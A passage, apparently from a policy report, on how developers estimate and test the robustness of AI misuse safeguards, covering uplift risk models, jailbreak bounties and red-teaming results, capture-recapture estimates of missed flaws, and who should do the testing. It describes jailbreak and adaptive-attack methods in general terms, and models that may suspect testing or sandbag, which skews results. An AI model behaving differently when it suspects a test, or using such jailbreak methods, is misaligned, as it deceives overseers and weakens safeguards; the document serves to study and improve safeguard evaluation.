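C2.2.3 is the weakest because every number in the uplift model except the evasion time depends at least partly on expert judgement, and nobody has observed the catastrophe in question. If the experts are wrong about how long attackers persist, better red-teaming won't correct the error.

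C1 matters because the calculation covers only one route. A developer might show that novices can't get help from a model with one kind of pathogen, even though the same model helps them with another.

Some evidence supports C2.1. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and OpenAI has delayed releases over safety. But such a promise becomes harder to keep as more customers depend on the model.

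The evidence for C2.2.1.5 has weakened since Clymer and colleagues argued that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in 8.8% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 2.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Anthropic, this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it suspects a test, its safeguards will look stronger than they are. These findings don't show that the models do this, but they make the possibility harder to dismiss.

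Small doubts about individual claims also add up. A reader who was 95% confident in each of the eleven claims, with unrelated doubts, would be only about 57% confident that all of them were true. The risk could still be below the limit if one claim were false, especially if the other estimates were cautious. But a reviewer should ask how much the result would change if each weak claim were false.

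### Three policies and a one-month deadline

The imaginary developer follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. After release, it keeps testing. Testers can spend months on an attack, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could.
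3. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

A month can be enough because attacks take time. Someone halfway through the 900-hour attack in the worked example has 450 hours left. If a universal jailbreak then appears, it cuts that to 300 hours, which is still seven and a half weeks at 40 hours a week.

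Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which the safeguards suddenly and completely failed. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. A developer that needs one month to respond would have about two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, as in a fire drill.

The three-month figure depends on how far below the limit the risk was at release. If safeguards in the worked example added exactly 600 hours, the risk would be at the limit on the day of release, and any useful new jailbreak would push it over. A developer that wants a month to respond has to release the model with the risk far enough below the limit to allow for that time.

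Some attacks are also much faster than the ones in the simulation. In a supervised laboratory test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. OpenAI's experts gave it no research ideas or directions. An attacker who got the same help through a jailbreak could finish long before a one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues leave threats this fast as an open problem. For cyberattacks, a developer needs to block most attempts as they happen and respond to new jailbreaks within hours.

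### When to test again

Developers who test continuously still need a formal retest when something important changes. The AI Security Institute expects developers to revise a safety case when a new route to harm emerges, when the parts of a route that don't involve AI get easier, or when someone discovers a clever jailbreak. Developers can use the inputs to the uplift model to identify other triggers and to see which part of the work to repeat.

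| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new universal jailbreak appears, or the price of one falls | Evasion time | Red-team test with that jailbreak, immediately |
| The developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | Help from the model and evasion time | Capability and safeguard tests |
| The developer loosens a filter to block fewer harmless requests | Evasion time | Red-team test of the new settings |
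| Someone finds a cheap way past the identity checks | Time lost to bans | Ban test |
| Equipment or materials become easier to get | Chance of success, with or without the model | Expert estimates and the risk calculation |
| Monitoring shows more attackers, or more persistent ones | Number of attempts and willingness to invest time | Risk calculation |
| A rival releases a capable model with weaker safeguards | Risk without the developer's model | Risk calculation |

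Developers should repeat the attack test after loosening a filter, though they may be tempted to skip it because customers welcome the change. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible if most of the removed blocks were false positives, but only a new attack test can confirm it. When Fable blocks a request in these fields, an older Claude model responds instead, so the test should grade those answers too.

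### How far to trust the estimate

The inputs are partly guesses, and the result is very sensitive to some of them. The next table repeats the worked example with different guesses about how long attackers persist.

| Average time attackers will invest | Successes added by the unprotected model | Successes added by the safeguarded model | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 5.0 | 1.1 | 78% |
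| 300 hours | 13.4 | 4.9 | 64% |
| 600 hours | 33.2 | 18.7 | 44% |

The safeguarded model meets the limit of 1.7 added successes in the first row and exceeds it by a factor of eleven in the last. If experts can't say whether the average is closer to 200 or 600 hours, the calculation isn't enough by itself to justify a release. The share of risk that the safeguards remove varies much less, so the calculation is more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards than for estimating how many attacks will succeed.

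Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally better than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values. The developer should publish results for a range of values, because a single figure doesn't show how much the result depends on guessed values.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make studies of uplift in human volunteers standard practice. Such studies could replace guesses about how much time a model saves with better estimates. They would reveal much less about how many people want to cause a catastrophe or how long those people would persist, since volunteers have different motives.

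Real catastrophes are too rare to check a developer's risk estimate against. Suppose a developer estimates 0.05 successful attacks a year, but the true rate is 0.2. The chance of five years without a successful attack would be 37%, compared with 78% if the estimate were right, so five such years are only weak evidence for the estimate. The developer can instead check data on more common events, such as how often accounts seek prohibited help and how long they continue after a refusal. This data leaves out attackers whom the monitoring misses, who may also be the most skilled.

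Attackers can also choose among several models. Suppose a rival's unprotected model reduces the task to 700 hours. The expected number of successes is then 9.7 a year before the developer releases anything. The task takes 900 hours with the developer's safeguarded model, so attackers will use the rival's, and the release adds no expected successes. Even if the safeguards added only 100 hours, the developer's model would provide no uplift by this measure. If two companies each treated the other's weak safeguards as part of the background, both could report zero added risk while about ten attacks a year succeeded.

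Developers can avoid this by reporting the total risk as well as the risk their own model adds. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes this as a main aim of the Risk Reports that Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. Anthropic should be candid in them about the absolute risk, even where it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Clymer and colleagues also let their testers use other AI models, to cover attackers who combine several systems.

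The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but attackers share methods. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a universal jailbreak circulates all year. In the worked example, this raises the average only from 5.0 to 5.8 successes, but in a year when the jailbreak circulates, all the attackers benefit at once and there are 13.5 successes. Developers should therefore set a limit for such a bad year as well as for the average, because the average obscures the kind of failure they most need to prepare for.

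The second policy partly addresses this, because testers look for jailbreaks in the same places as attackers. It works less well against a closed group that never publishes its methods. In its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic judges it unlikely that an attacker will get a highly effective jailbreak privately from someone else. It also judges it unlikely that attackers will make such a jailbreak themselves, abuse exemptions for trusted users or steal the model.

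### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide now

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal Safeguards Report when it made its recommendation on GPT-6 Astra. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for public release. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In the uplift model, this restriction reduces the number of attackers who can try.

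OpenAI's reasoning about biology resembles a verbal version of the uplift model. The company worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It intends refusals, blocks and bans to make that help slow and difficult to get. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs.

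The public summary doesn't include the numbers needed to repeat the calculation.

| Part of the calculation | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|
| Time to evade the safeguards | A goal that universal jailbreaks should take "considerable time and effort" to discover |
| Testing effort | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated red-teaming |
| Number and persistence of attackers | No estimate |
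| Acceptable risk | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Response to new jailbreaks | A rapid-response team that works around the clock |

The GPU-hours show that OpenAI searched extensively, but they don't show how much work a successful attack took. The automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that both got prohibited help and met OpenAI's severity criteria. To use these results in an uplift model, a reader would need to know how many hours each tester spent and when each jailbreak was found.

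SecureBio also ran its BioTIER questions on a version of Astra with safeguards. That version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra still answered about one dangerous request in six without a jailbreak. By OpenAI's reasoning about repeated help, this may be tolerable if those answers don't help with the difficult steps, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they do.

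OpenAI has since made its process more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its stricter approach, which is some evidence that a review can stop a release.

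Anthropic also relies on judgement, using a qualitative standard. For Claude Opus 4, it required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks that yield long chains of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not narrower jailbreaks. The safeguards protect less well where a small amount of guidance is enough to cause harm, which is also where Clymer and colleagues find their safety case hardest to make.

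When Anthropic is unsure how well its safeguards will hold, it blocks more requests than it thinks necessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, Fable for the public with strict safeguards and Mythos for vetted users with looser ones. Because the new model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic announced a temporarily wider margin for that model too. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

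A wider margin is a sensible response to uncertainty, and it doesn't require guessing the number of attackers. But without an estimate of the risk, it is hard to tell whether the margin is wide enough or when the developer can safely narrow it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, with probabilities expressed in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The same format would suit an argument about misuse, particularly if each claim came with the test result that would disprove it.

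An earlier Anthropic risk report also includes a risk-benefit determination, which the safety case by Clymer and colleagues lacks. Their model can include some benefits indirectly. For example, if defenders use an AI system to repair critical software, they lower every attacker's chance of success, even for attackers who use other AI systems. Other benefits, such as faster medical research, don't reduce the risk of an attack. A company that accepts more risk because of these benefits should state them separately from the risk estimate, so that readers can see whether the safeguards met the risk limit or the company decided to exceed it.

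## How to tell whether a safeguard evaluation is itself reliable

A developer that releases a model because its safeguards passed a test is relying on the test as much as on the safeguards. But different kinds of evidence can give opposite impressions. The head of AISI's red team says in *State of Jailbreaks* that social media posts make models look very easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break.

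Evaluators can check a method in five ways before they trust its results.

| Check | What a reliable method would show | Has anyone done it for safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Independent teams get similar results on the same system | In part |
| Planted flaws | Testers find most of the flaws that somebody put there on purpose | No published example is known |
| Weakened safeguard | The weakened version scores worse than the full one | Yes, with recorded attacks |
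| Agreement | Different methods rank systems in the same order | In part, with mixed results |
| Prediction | Results match what attackers find later | In part |

### Several teams, one system

AISI and FAR.AI both tested GPT-5's safeguards. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that these safeguards protected better against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. AISI also judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger. However, neither team has published a figure that readers could compare with the other's. Both teams worked with OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

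More teams have attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that the company trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions. If two of those teams attacked the same version, comparing their results would be a real replication, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

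OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own tests on each other's models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model for these tests, so the results are better evidence about the models than about the products.

In a proper replication, two teams would attack the same frozen version with the same requests, grader and number of hours, and would not talk to each other until they had finished. Their results would still differ by chance. If two equally good teams each spent 400 hours and found twelve jailbreaks between them, the split would be eight to four or more uneven about 39% of the time, so a result of eight to four is weak evidence that one team is more effective.

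### Planted flaws and weakened safeguards

To plant flaws, a developer weakens an isolated copy of its system in, say, ten places without telling the testers where. If the testers find six of the planted flaws and nine real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real flaws too, which suggests there are 15 real flaws in all. With only ten planted flaws, the share they find could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the true number could be from 10 to 34. The estimate is also likely to be too low, because a developer can only plant kinds of flaws it already knows about.

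Anthropic once ran something like this test by accident. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a trial in which one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had worked, but a mistake in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The trial could therefore detect a flaw outside the classifiers, but one accidental flaw is too few to estimate what share of such flaws it would miss.

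The same paper includes a check with weakened safeguards. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts on four versions of the system.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The method put the versions in the right order. In separate automated tests, classifiers built on smaller models or trained on less data generally did worse too, as expected. But the testers had written their prompts to beat the full system, and many had reworded the requests until they asked for something milder. That is probably why even the unprotected model scored only 16%. People writing new attacks against the weakened versions might have found much easier ways to beat them.

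The differences in the table are also large. A method that can distinguish 14% from 0.5% may not be able to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, because that would take about 4,700 prompts per version. Developers often need to detect small differences, for example after loosening a filter slightly. A harder check would give human testers the full system and a slightly weakened one without telling them which was which.

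### When methods disagree

The random and expert searches behind FAR.AI's leaderboard gave very similar results about which defences are weak. For the two models that failed, Timm and colleagues compared average attack success rates in each of the five domains and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. But both searches used the same techniques, requests and grader, so some of the agreement comes from this shared setup. If the grader misjudges biology, for instance, the same error affects both searches.

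Evaluation methods that have less in common agree less. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 refused BioTIER's questions about dangerous biology only 52% of the time, compared with 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet FAR.AI found many universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.5. These results can both be right because the tests differ. BioTIER's questions are undisguised and cover only biology, a domain in which FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI disguises its requests and covers four other domains as well. A developer that permits more questions may also still be better at blocking the ones it forbids. Evaluators who check one method against another therefore have to make sure that both measure the same thing.

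A larger disagreement concerns the best-defended models. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, but FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its 1,500 attacks. This is partly because they tested different systems. AISI based its statement on models released up to October 2025, and FAR.AI ran its tests the following summer. But that doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because AISI also broke GPT-5.6 before its launch, though OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses AISI reported.

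The main reason is probably that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which even its expert didn't tailor to any particular model, while AISI's testers adapt theirs to each system they test. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this explanation. It covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. Fixed disguises almost never worked on the two Anthropic models, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted. Other defences with near-perfect published scores have failed against attackers who adapt.

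Timm and colleagues also rewrote the public techniques they used, because they expected developers to have blocked exact copies of well-known attacks. But a developer with a large safeguards team may also have trained its defences on the underlying techniques, and would then probably do better in FAR.AI's test than against new techniques.

The costs don't conflict either. The estimate of more than $14,000 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies only to random searches of FAR.AI's collection. The seven hours AISI's expert needed for one well-defended system would cost about $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour.

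### Constitutional Classifiers from trial to production

Anthropic's classifiers provide the best public evidence on whether safeguard tests predict later results, because the company has published several rounds of testing and reported the hours spent or the number of attempts.

In a private trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard over two months, and 183 took an active part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reported jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

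The trial also revealed problems that a test of the classifiers alone would not have shown. Besides the software mistake, Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports had mostly exploited the grader instead of defeating the safeguard. The questions also varied greatly in difficulty. Over 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A trial with ten questions like the easiest one might have ended very differently.

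However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The trial therefore couldn't show whether a usable version would withstand attacks.

Anthropic then built a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. No single type of attack got the model to answer all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

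From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which anyone could try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The demonstration showed that universal jailbreaks existed for a version much closer to a usable product. If Anthropic had planned it for five days instead of seven, it would have reported that nobody had succeeded.

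Finding no universal jailbreaks in the trial is compatible with finding one in the demonstration. After 4,720 hours without a success, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,600 hours. At that rate, the demonstration's 3,700 hours would produce two or three. The trial therefore did not rule out the demonstration's result, even ignoring the different questions and what was probably a different version of the classifiers. The demonstration did contradict the stronger reading of the automated test, that blocking each type of attack on some of the questions meant protection against universal jailbreaks.

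The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker would have more than a week to work and possibly a larger reward. The automated grader mistakenly refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question, so Anthropic regraded the answers of two participants who had stopped one question short.

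Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design and three successors. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
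| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 in the bounty, but outside experts found some | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers needed 27 hours on average to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for the older design. Its classifiers judged requests and answers separately, a weakness that those attacks revealed and that neither the trial nor the demonstration had led Anthropic to fix. The exchange classifier reads the two together, and testers needed 100 hours to find its one universal jailbreak. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. That difference worried Cunningham and colleagues, who expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

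The two-stage version saves computing power by sending only suspicious exchanges to the classifier that needs more of it. Its results are the clearest warning in the series that a bounty measures only how well a safeguard holds up against the people who take part. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

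Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version. Testers had spent about 1,736 hours on it, well under half the time of the first trial. At 95% confidence, finding none in that time is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, so this result is weaker evidence than the earlier finding of none, which preceded the public demonstration. The post also attributes the 2025 jailbreak to a bug bounty, though it came from the public demonstration.

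The fall in high-risk flaws is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The protected model, the bounty's rules and some of the questions also changed between versions. The improvement is plausible because the newer design corrects a known weakness, but a trial with experts like those who broke the two-stage version would be better evidence than more hours of the same bounty.

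False positives proved easier to predict. Anthropic set the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The test overestimated the refusal rate by less than a factor of three, and Anthropic could check the real rate without waiting for an attacker.

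### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

When two teams attack the same system, the overlap between their findings can indicate how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it found a third of all the flaws, its 10 are a third of the total, so there are 30. In general:

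> estimated total = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) ÷ flaws found by both

The teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 12 that neither has found. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 5 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be 24 instead of 30, and with 3 it would be 40.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one team finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Neither assumption holds for jailbreaks. Both teams tend to find the easy flaws, so their findings overlap heavily, which makes it look as if they have found most of what exists. For example, a system might have 20 ordinary flaws, each of which either team has a 50% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones that neither team has time to find. Each team would find about 10 flaws, with about 5 in common. The formula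 would then estimate a total of 20 flaws, leaving out all 30 hard ones.

Teams that read the same papers and use the same tools also find the same flaws, which lowers the estimate further. Evaluators should therefore treat 30 as a minimum in most cases. The formula can also give too high a total if the teams specialise. If one attacks only through long conversations and the other only through uploaded files, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high.

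The evaluators must also decide what counts as the same flaw before they compare lists, because treating two variants of one attack as separate flaws reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The developer must not change the system until both teams have finished. If it fixes the first team's 12 flaws before the second team starts, the evaluators will have no overlap from which to make an estimate.

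No published safeguard test appears to estimate how many flaws it missed, although AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI may already have the lists needed to do so. Even a good estimate wouldn't measure risk directly, because twelve missed flaws could all be minor or could include a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

### Developers who train against the test

Developers should train their safeguards on every attack they know, but a test made up of those attacks then becomes too easy.

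The usual protection is to keep some attacks out of training. Sharma and colleagues held back 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques not used to prepare the training data, including some entirely new ones. The 95% figure comes from attacks of this kind. However, they also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible, within limits on false positives. If that dataset included the held-back attacks, the figure is somewhat inflated.

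For one automated test, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. Separating the data by person is stricter, because each attacker has habits that a classifier could learn. But when they combined two detectors, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test data. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the result. It would be cleaner to choose the weights on one set of attacks and report the result on another.

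Public leaderboards face the same problem. FAR.AI shared an unredacted version of its report with the companies before publication, partly so that they could improve their security. This was responsible, but a better score next time may reflect repairs to these particular weaknesses. FAR.AI can draw new combinations of techniques from its pool of more than 100 million, which makes memorising individual attacks pointless. But all the combinations use the same 67 techniques, and a developer could train on those.

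To check whether training on a published test has inflated a safeguard's score, evaluators can write new attacks and compare the results. A filter might block 99% of the attacks in the published test but only 80% of new ones by the same writers. The new attacks may be harder, so the evaluators can also run both sets on a system whose developer has seen neither. If that system blocks 70% of each, the sets are about equally hard, and the 19-point gap probably comes from training on the published test.

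### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. AISI found that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when told to, though by December 2025 researchers had not caught one doing so unprompted.

A model that treats a request as a likely test could refuse more often. It could also answer more often, on the grounds that answering a test does no harm, which would make the safeguard look weaker.

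If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, the size of the resulting error depends on how often it becomes suspicious. Suppose a model became suspicious in 8.8% of safeguard tests, the rate OpenAI saw for Astra in simulated coding tasks. If it refused every request in those cases and 90% otherwise, its measured refusal rate would be 90.9%, less than a percentage point too high. If it became suspicious half the time, the measured refusal rate would be 95%, and the measured failure rate would be half the true one. The figure for coding tasks may not apply to harmful requests, and a model may recognise a test without any visible sign.

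Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by using pairs of requests for the same harmful help. One request looks like a benchmark question, and the other has the untidy wording and background of a real conversation. If a model refuses 98% of the first kind and 90% of the second, 90% is the better estimate of its refusal rate in real use. The difference may come from the wording alone, so evaluators should also compare results with and without an explicit statement that the conversation is a test.

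Separate classifiers are less likely to recognise a test in this sense, but they can also respond to wording. Anthropic avoided part of the problem by running the production classifiers on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, and counting how often they would have refused. This method works for measuring false positives but less well for attacks, because nobody knows how many real attacks the traffic contains.

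### What happens after release

The obvious way to check an evaluation's prediction is to look at later attacks by outsiders. SC Media reported that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. The groups had obtained instructions for explosive or incendiary devices, whereas OpenAI had concentrated its extra safeguards on biology, so the claims show little about whether the biological testing was right. A later attack shows that a prediction failed only if it elicits the kind of harmful output the test covered, from the configuration the evaluators tested, with resources that were predicted to be insufficient.

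Bounty programmes can produce better-defined evidence. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced that its testers would move on to the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 when the model was released in May, and that the company would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks from others. The number of jailbreaks found is almost uninformative without the number of hours spent looking for them. If a pre-release test found one universal jailbreak per 500 hours and bounty participants then spent 5,000 hours on the same system, the company should expect about ten. Finding one or two would suggest that the first test was too pessimistic or that the participants were less skilled.

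Bounties miss many capable attackers. Someone who can sell a jailbreak on the black market has a reason not to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe skilled people who stay away because they would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and programmes that run for only a month or two or cover only one product. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, so a low number of reports to these companies is little evidence that their safeguards work.

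The developer also decides which reports count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies mostly don't publish their criteria for grading severity, and have a reason to give low grades because a confirmed universal jailbreak is bad publicity. A company may also fear that a record of known flaws could help someone sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely more on their own experience than on systematic data, but the incentives they describe would all reduce the number of flaws on record.

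Reports of actual misuse are the most direct evidence of the harm that safeguards should prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. Such cases confirm that real attackers try to get past safeguards and sometimes succeed. But they rarely show how many others tried and gave up, which a developer would need to know to check a predicted success rate.

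Misuse statistics also depend on how well the company detects misuse. Suppose there are 100 cases one year and monitoring catches 40% of them, so the company reports 40. The next year there are 200 cases, but attackers have learned to avoid the monitoring, which now catches 15%. The company reports 30, so misuse appears to have fallen by a quarter even though it has doubled. A company that publishes misuse figures should also publish the share of planted test cases that its monitoring caught in the same period.

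## Which bodies should carry out the testing

A safeguard test involves four jobs: setting the requirement, attacking the safeguards, checking the results and deciding whether to release the model. Developers still do most of this themselves. Kumari reported in November 2026 that much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Dividing the jobs among several bodies makes sense, because the people best able to find a flaw often have no power to get it fixed.

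### Six kinds of tester

The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Body | Access to the deployed system | Independence | Attack skill | Ability to keep findings secret | Power to require a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | None | High at the largest companies | Strong | Full |
| Government institute | Deep, if the developer agrees | High, apart from political pressure | High | Strong | None of its own |
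| Non-profit | Depends on the agreement | Moderate to high | High in its own field | Good | None |
| Commercial firm | Depends on the contract | Lower, because the developer is a customer | High at specialist firms | Good | None |
| Public bounty | What any customer gets | Mixed, because the developer judges the reports | Very uneven | Weak without confidentiality agreements | None |
| Auditor or regulator | Good where the law grants it | High, if the developer can't choose the auditor | Usually low | Good | Strong for a regulator, none for an auditor |

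A developer's red team can switch off safeguards one at a time and report a flaw to the engineers the same day, but it works for people who want to release the model. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objected at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

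A rival developer has the skill to test safeguards and a reason to look hard for flaws. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did worse on jailbreak tests of their trained-in safeguards than on several other tests (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). But a rival also benefits from bad-looking results, and a company has good reason not to show a competitor how its classifiers work.

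Government institutes don't sell models and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. AISI's agreement with Microsoft covers safeguards, high-risk capabilities and society's resilience to AI. In October 2026, AISI also published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need. Such advice could help set requirements, but companies are free to ignore it.

Neither AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to fix its safeguards, though a government may have the power to stop a product. The US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but cutting off foreign users was a crude response to one bypass.

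Non-profits have different strengths. SecureBio's biologists can recognise a dangerous answer, and FAR.AI's red team specialises in jailbreaks. METR mostly studies what models do on their own initiative. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. That assessment provides little evidence about whether a novice could get help with a weapon from a public chat app.

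A long list of outside testers may include few who tested the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the outside work it arranged for GPT-5 as capability assessments, on subjects such as autonomy, deception and hacking. AISI tested the biological safeguards separately. Readers of a system card should check what each tester examined before relying on the number of testers.

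Commercial firms can offer specialist skills, but they depend on repeat business from developers. The developer can also choose which results to publicise. Suppose it hires three firms, each with a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their results are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one firm misses the flaw, and the developer could then quote only that firm. Naming all the testers before the work starts, and publishing a result from each, would prevent this.

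Public bounties bring in the greatest variety of attackers but give them the least information. They suit the period after release. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, argued at the 2024 workshop that every system will have vulnerabilities and that companies should prepare for them (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)*, 2024). On that view, a bounty is part of maintenance and should continue even if a month passes with no vulnerabilities reported.

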